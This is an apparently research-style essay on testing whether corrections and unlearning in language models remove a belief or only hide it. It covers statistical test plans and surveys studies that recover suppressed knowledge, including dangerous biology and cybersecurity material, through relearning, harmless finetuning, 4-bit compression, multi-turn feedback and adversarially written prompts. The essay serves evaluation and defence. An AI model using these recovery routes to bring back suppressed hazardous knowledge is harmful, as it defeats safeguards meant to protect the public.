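Fabien Roger, a co-author of *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, has proposed a stricter test. A developer teaches a model 100 false facts, trains it to tell true facts from false ones using 50 of them, and checks whether it can classify the other 50. If it can, the model has kept some information that marks the implanted facts as false. Roger proposes training the model because he thinks a few examples of the right kind are very effective at making it use what it knows. He considers behavioural tests decent evidence for today's weaker models but is pessimistic about relying on them with powerful models that understand their situation.

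This test resembles the adversarial probe but is harder to pass, because finetuning can draw on anything the model computes, while a probe can use only one direction at one layer. He expected that the models researchers had so far taught false facts would fail it.

A developer could adapt the test to corrections. After correcting 100 false beliefs, the developer would use 50 of them to train the model to pick out the answer it used to give, then test it on the other 50. Success would suggest that the old beliefs are still recoverable, but the model might also be guessing which mistakes people tend to make, as someone who knows that swallows are birds can still do. The developer should therefore give the same training to a similar model that never held these beliefs and compare the results.

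Fifty test items give only moderate precision. When each item has two options, a model that guesses will get 32 or more right about 3 percent of the time, so 32 is a reasonable threshold for detecting leftover information. A model that identifies 60 percent of the old answers on average would reach that threshold only about a third of the time. The test also needs many changed beliefs, so it can't assess a single correction.

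### A test plan for one corrected belief

A developer could test the swallow belief with the following questions, none of which should appear in the training data. Robins are the comparison because the model classified them correctly from the start.

| Kind of question | Example | Number | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, in several forms and languages | What kind of animal is a swallow? | 200 | Same questions about robins |
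| Consequences | How does a swallow breathe? | 200 | Same questions about robins |
| Tasks | Write care instructions for an injured swallow | 50 | Same tasks for robins |
| Rough estimates | How much air does a swallow breathe in a day? | 50 | Same estimates for robins |
| Scrutiny | Your recent training contained errors. From first principles, what is a swallow? | 100 | Same wording about robins |
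| Debate | A second model argues that swallows are fish | 50 | The same argument about robins |
| Multiple choice | Options include "I don't know", in shuffled positions | 100 | An irrelevant sentence in its place |
| Overcorrection | Is a trout a fish? | 200 | The original model's answers |

The original model should answer every question too. Slocum and colleagues found that, even before finetuning, their model leaned towards some of the false accounts of events after its cutoff, so a high score after training didn't always mean the training had worked. A second comparison model, finetuned on the same amount of unrelated text, would show how much of any change comes from finetuning in general.

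The judge should see a true and a false account without knowing which is which, and a person should check a sample of its decisions. The judge sorts each answer into one of five groups: true, the old claim in any wording, a new false claim, an admission of ignorance, or unusable. Leaving out unclear answers, as Slocum and colleagues did, can inflate a model's score. If 40 of 100 answers are true, 10 repeat the old claim and 50 are unclear, the share of true answers is 80 percent without the unclear answers and 40 percent with them.

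The sample has to be larger than in studies that average over many facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used six to eight questions of each kind for each of 25 facts, which is enough for an average but not for a verdict on one of them. To see how uncertain a result is, the developer can compute a Wilson interval, which works better than the usual approximation when a proportion is near 0 or 1. For a share $\hat p$ of right answers among $n$ questions, the 95 percent interval is

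$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Suppose the model answers 184 of the 200 questions about consequences correctly, so $\hat p = 0.92$. The numerator is $0.9296 \pm 0.0388$ and the denominator is 1.0192, which gives an interval from 87.4 to 95.0 percent. Seven right answers out of eight would give an interval from 53 to 98 percent.

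The formula assumes independent answers. If the developer instead asks 40 questions five times each, the 200 answers contain less information. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, this is $200/3 \approx 67$, and the interval widens to 83–96 percent. Writing new questions is better than repeating old ones.

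The developer should also decide in advance how far the corrected belief may fall short of the comparison, such as 5 percentage points. If the model answers 190 of the 200 questions about robins correctly, the difference is 3 points, with an approximate 95 percent interval from −2 to 8. This result is consistent with no difference, but it doesn't establish that the difference is below 5 points. Establishing that would take about 1,160 questions about each bird if the true rates were 92 and 95 percent.

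Each kind of question needs its own pass mark, because a model that answers direct questions perfectly but concedes every debate could still have a high average. There should also be a limit on how often the old claim appears. If it appears in none of 200 independent answers, the upper end of the interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 1.9 percent. Getting that below 1 percent takes 381 answers with no recurrence.

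## Whether the false belief returns

A corrected model can pass every test and later give the old answer again, even if no one attacks it. This may happen after a customer finetunes it on support tickets, a phone maker compresses its weights to fit them into memory, or a user argues with it for twenty minutes. Whether the false belief returns depends largely on whether training removed it or only made it harder to elicit.

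### A silent output is not a lost belief

In *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026), the researchers studied a network small enough to tell these two outcomes apart. It squeezes 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Its output for one feature, B, is

$$\max(0,\; s + b),$$

where $s$ is a score that tends to be higher when B is present and $b$ is a constant. Training the network to stop reporting B can simply make $b$ very negative. Suppose $s$ is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With $b = 0$, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.1. With $b = -1$, both are zero, but the score still contains the difference.

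The researchers measured how often an input with B got a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. In 100 networks, suppression brought this measure down to about 0.5, and restoring $b$ alone raised it to 0.815. When training could also alter the earlier layer, restoring $b$ had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe could barely detect B inside the network, although more flexible predictors still found traces of it.

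They also found that one intervention gave a false sign of recovery. It increased the output for B, but increased it even more for inputs that lacked B. The same false sign could appear in a language model. If a corrected model starts calling swallows fish again, but also starts calling robins fish, it has probably become worse at the whole subject rather than recovered one old belief.

### Relearning tests

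A relearning test retrains an unlearned model on a little data and checks whether the suppressed knowledge returns. If the retraining data contains the answers, the model may just learn them again. For this reason, Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, criticize evaluations that put substantial new information into the model.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test that avoids the problem. They used facts that can't be deduced from one another, retrained the unlearned model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out facts returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). At that rate, a model that originally answered 80 percent of the questions correctly would answer about 70 percent correctly after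 retraining.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes a check on the retraining test. The researchers trained invented birthdays into some layers of a model and applied gradient ascent only to other layers, so the birthdays should still have been in the weights. Retraining recovered them, which shows that the test can detect hidden facts.

A developer who has corrected only one false belief can't divide it into two groups of facts, but could compare how quickly different models learn the false belief. If a model that never held it needs 40 examples before it classifies swallows as fish, and the corrected model needs four, much of the old belief is probably still there.

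### Later finetuning

Most finetuning is unrelated to the suppressed subject, but it can still undo some of the unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that unlearned abilities returned after finetuning on harmless data. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, researchers finetuned models on school mathematics after applying one of six unlearning methods to each. For five of the six methods, the models then answered more questions correctly about the dangerous knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten.

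The rise overstates how much of the false belief returned. With gradient difference, the model's general knowledge also improved, so the model may just have recovered from damage. When the researchers read the recovered answers, only 40 to 47 percent looked genuine, and the rest contradicted themselves or made no sense.

Whether suppressed content returns also depends on the kind of finetuning. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* describes an experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. After finetuning on a writing task, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. Finetuning on synthetic stories produced almost no long copied passages. Alignment training, not unlearning, had suppressed this text, but the contrast suggests that a developer who finds one finetuning dataset harmless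 can't assume that all others are.

### Compression

According to *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, developers routinely compress a model before deploying it by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits. The paper cites a 2024 finding by Zhang and others (not the group behind NPO) that 4-bit storage restores a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge.

Rounding is a likely explanation. Four bits allow 16 values. If these run evenly from −0.75 to 0.75, they are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.35. If unlearning had moved that weight to 0.37, it would still round to 0.35, and this part of the change would be lost. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.006 apart, so the two weights stay distinct.

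If unlearning shifts each weight by only 0.001, and the weights are spread evenly between the 4-bit values, about 99 percent of them will exactly match the original model's weights after both are compressed to 4 bits. The rest cross a rounding boundary and move to the next 4-bit value. Small updates and a strong retain penalty protect neighbouring knowledge, but they probably also make a correction more likely to be lost in rounding.

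### Long conversations

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary conversation weakens unlearning. They suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology in Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, then asked the models four-option multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a simulated user told the model when its first answer was wrong and asked it to try again. The table gives percentage accuracy for Llama. The last column shows results from a separate test of general knowledge, without feedback.

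| Model | First answer | After feedback on errors | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 55.2 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Guessing reaches 50 percent after feedback because the model can rule out its first answer. The NPO model did much better. It also improved from 24.9 to 47.8 percent when the user asked it to reconsider without saying whether its first answer was right.

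The result is hard to interpret because the models trained with gradient ascent and NPO had lost nearly all their measured general knowledge, as the last column shows. They may have been unable to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Llama after NPO and Zephyr after gradient ascent both scored exactly 24.90 percent on their first answers, which is consistent with each always choosing the same letter. The feedback may then have restored their ability to choose an answer. That would show that the models still had the biology knowledge, but not how well a more precise unlearning method hides it.

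The RMU model kept its general knowledge and recovered little of the suppressed knowledge. It changed only 18 percent of its wrong answers after feedback. About 39 percent of those changes were right, calculated from the reported figures, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Pan and Wang attribute this stability more to rigidity than to deeper removal. But after a conversation about the suppressed subject, the model's general knowledge score fell from 55.2 to 23.0 percent. If RMU were used to correct a false belief about swallows, a user's mention of swallows might leave the model unable to discuss anything else.

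Earlier conversation had smaller effects when it included no feedback on the tested question. With NPO, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.3 to 31.3 percent after questions on the target subject, and to 31.8 percent after unrelated questions about sociology.

### Unusual wording

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared six unlearning methods on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset. Microsoft Research presented the work on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. Two of the methods only changed the prompt and performed poorly in standard tests, so the researchers stress-tested the other four. A second model wrote prompts to recover 40 forgotten answers and revised the prompts that failed. The researchers tested each of the four methods on 320 combinations of question and prompt type.

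| Method | Forgetting score in standard test | Attempts that recovered information |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The forgetting score measures how closely a model resembles one that was never trained on data about the authors, and 1 is the best result. SimNPO scored almost 1, but three quarters of the attempts to extract information from the model still succeeded.

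These rates probably overestimate what the models remembered. An attempt counted as successful if an automatic judge gave it a leakage score above 0.2 out of 1. One person checked ten of the judge's decisions and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the model had invented a plausible wrong answer and the judge counted it as a leak. Some right answers are also easy to guess, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City. The stress test did not include a model that was never trained on these authors, which would have shown how often guesses and judging errors produce a success.

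Translating the questions without other changes recovered information in only 2.95 percent of 1,116 cases, whereas Lu and Koehn found that falsehoods spread much more widely between languages. However, the 2.95 percent figure is based on word overlap, which may have missed correct answers in other languages. If the researchers compared the answers with English references, a correct answer in Arabic or Hindi would have scored close to zero.

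Studies of models that write out their reasoning need similar care. Forgotten content sometimes appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, and researchers take this gap as evidence of memory. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replaced the reasoning with a short unrelated opening. In one run, this lowered the rate of forgotten answers by as much as the gap, with the weights unchanged. The gap may therefore reflect the text before the answer as much as anything in the weights.

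### Looking inside unlearned models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026) examines publicly available models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, on which the unlearned models' scores had fallen towards chance. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on more than half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone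 carry out an attack.

The methods hid knowledge in different ways. The methods that scored best on standard measures disrupted the model's calculations whenever the text was about cybersecurity. With gradient ascent and NPO, the model seemed to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. In some of the models, undoing a small part of the change restored lost answers, while undoing a random part did almost nothing.

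Suppression near the end of the model's computation would be a particular problem for a false belief, because the model could still infer internally that swallows are fish and use this when someone asks how they breathe, even if it no longer writes "swallows are fish". This may be one reason why the consequences of a belief often survive its suppression.

### What carries over to a corrected belief

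Nearly all of these experiments suppressed true or private information, where any recoverable trace is a failure. A developer who corrects a false belief can accept some traces. A person who has learned that whales are mammals can still remember having thought they were fish, and a model may need to recognize a misconception in order to correct it. The correction fails if the model relies on the old claim again in normal use. High recovery rates under determined questioning are therefore less worrying here, except on contested subjects where someone has a reason to make the model repeat a falsehood.

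Teaching the truth should also make a relapse less likely, because the false answer must overtake a strong rival. Let $d$ be the log-probability of the truth minus that of the false claim, with value $d_0$ before the correction and $d_1$ after it. Suppose a later change undoes a share $s$ of the correction, so that the difference becomes $(1-s)\,d_1 + s\,d_0$. The false claim then overtakes the truth when

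$$s > \frac{d_1}{d_1 - d_0}.$$

If the model first gives the truth a probability of 0.08 and the false claim 0.70, $d_0$ is −2.17. A weak correction that ends at 0.30 and 0.10 has $d_1 = 1.10$, so the false claim becomes more probable than the truth again after the model loses about 34 percent of the correction. A strong correction that ends at 0.90 and 0.01 has $d_1 = 4.50$, and the model must lose about 67 percent of it before this happens. This simple calculation assumes that teaching and suppression fade at the same rate, which nobody has established.

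Teaching the model the truth gives only limited protection against the false belief returning. Compressing the model could round away nearly the whole correction, including the part that taught the truth, and the model would then return to its old answer. Further training may erode the truth less than it would an implanted falsehood, because accurate text about swallows supports the truth. But when a false belief is implicit, the true statements it was inferred from could still lead the model back to it.

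The closest direct tests suggest that training a model on a different answer does not reliably keep the old one from returning. Gupta and colleagues recovered information about as often after AltPO as after NPO, though AltPO trains the model on several invented answers and does not strengthen a single replacement. Deeb and Roger included a method that trains the model on incorrect facts, and retraining still recovered most of the original ones. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) studied small targeted changes to the weights, including edits that replace one answer with another. The earlier answer returned for 38.6 percent of altered inputs across five models and six datasets.

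In the first two cases, the old answer came from the original training data and the substitute was invented. In a correction, the substitute is true, which should help it last. No published experiment seems to have replaced a naturally occurring false belief with the truth and then tested whether the correction survives relearning, compression and long conversations. Such an experiment should include a model that was taught the truth without suppression of the false belief, to show whether suppression adds any lasting protection.

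### Monitoring after deployment

Developers should test the exact version that people will use. If they plan to release a 4-bit model, they should ask the 4-bit model the questions about swallows. They should repeat the tests after every finetuning run and every change to the compression or system prompt. The tests should include conversations in which a user wrongly rejects the true answer. A customer who finetunes the model needs the same questions, because the developer may never see the resulting version.

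A returning false belief can show up in the model's probabilities before it shows up in its answers. If finetuning lowers the probability of the true claim from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises that of the false claim from 0.01 to 0.35, the model still usually answers correctly, but the margin between the two has shrunk from 0.89 to 0.20. If the margins on the comparison questions about robins shrink by the same amount, the finetuning has probably weakened the model's knowledge in general.

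Real conversations can reveal failures that the fixed test questions miss. If the old claim returns in 1 percent of relevant conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case, because $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. For an obscure subject, collecting 300 relevant conversations may take months, so the fixed test questions remain necessary.

Goel et al. (2026) propose a risk score based on knowledge that remains in a model's internal representations after unlearning. They designed it to protect privacy by letting a system decline sensitive questions. When the unlearned knowledge is a false belief, a high score could instead prompt the system to consult a reliable source before answering, though they did not test this use.

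If monitoring shows that the false belief has returned, the developer can go back to the last good version or repeat the correction on the new one. Both require a record of the original correction and its training text. The record is also useful for the next model, which may well form the same false belief if it is trained on the same corpus.

### When to retrain instead

Retraining from scratch on cleaned data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the new model is never trained on the removed text. But it takes far more compute than correcting the existing model. If the original training used 2 trillion tokens and the correction used 80,000 documents of 500 tokens each, or 40 million tokens, retraining a model of the same size would process 50,000 times as much text.

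Retraining from scratch on filtered data doesn't guarantee complete removal either. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. If that means a third of the margin above guessing, a model that scored 55 percent on four-option questions would drop to 45 percent.

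Retraining on cleaned data is the better choice when the falsehood has identifiable sources, such as a batch of fabricated articles, and when it has affected so many answers that correcting them one by one is impractical. Every method failed RESTOR's broad corruption test, which also supports retraining in such cases. Retraining also makes more sense if an error could cause serious harm or if the developer will release the weights publicly, since nobody can monitor or recall every copy. If a new model is already due, cleaning its data adds little to the cost.

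When cleaning the training data, the developer must distinguish articles that assert a falsehood from articles that debunk it. A filter that deletes every page mentioning both swallows and fish would remove some of the best evidence against the belief. If the false belief is implicit, there may be nothing to delete. In that case, the developer should add clear text about what swallows are, and test the new model for the old belief before releasing it.
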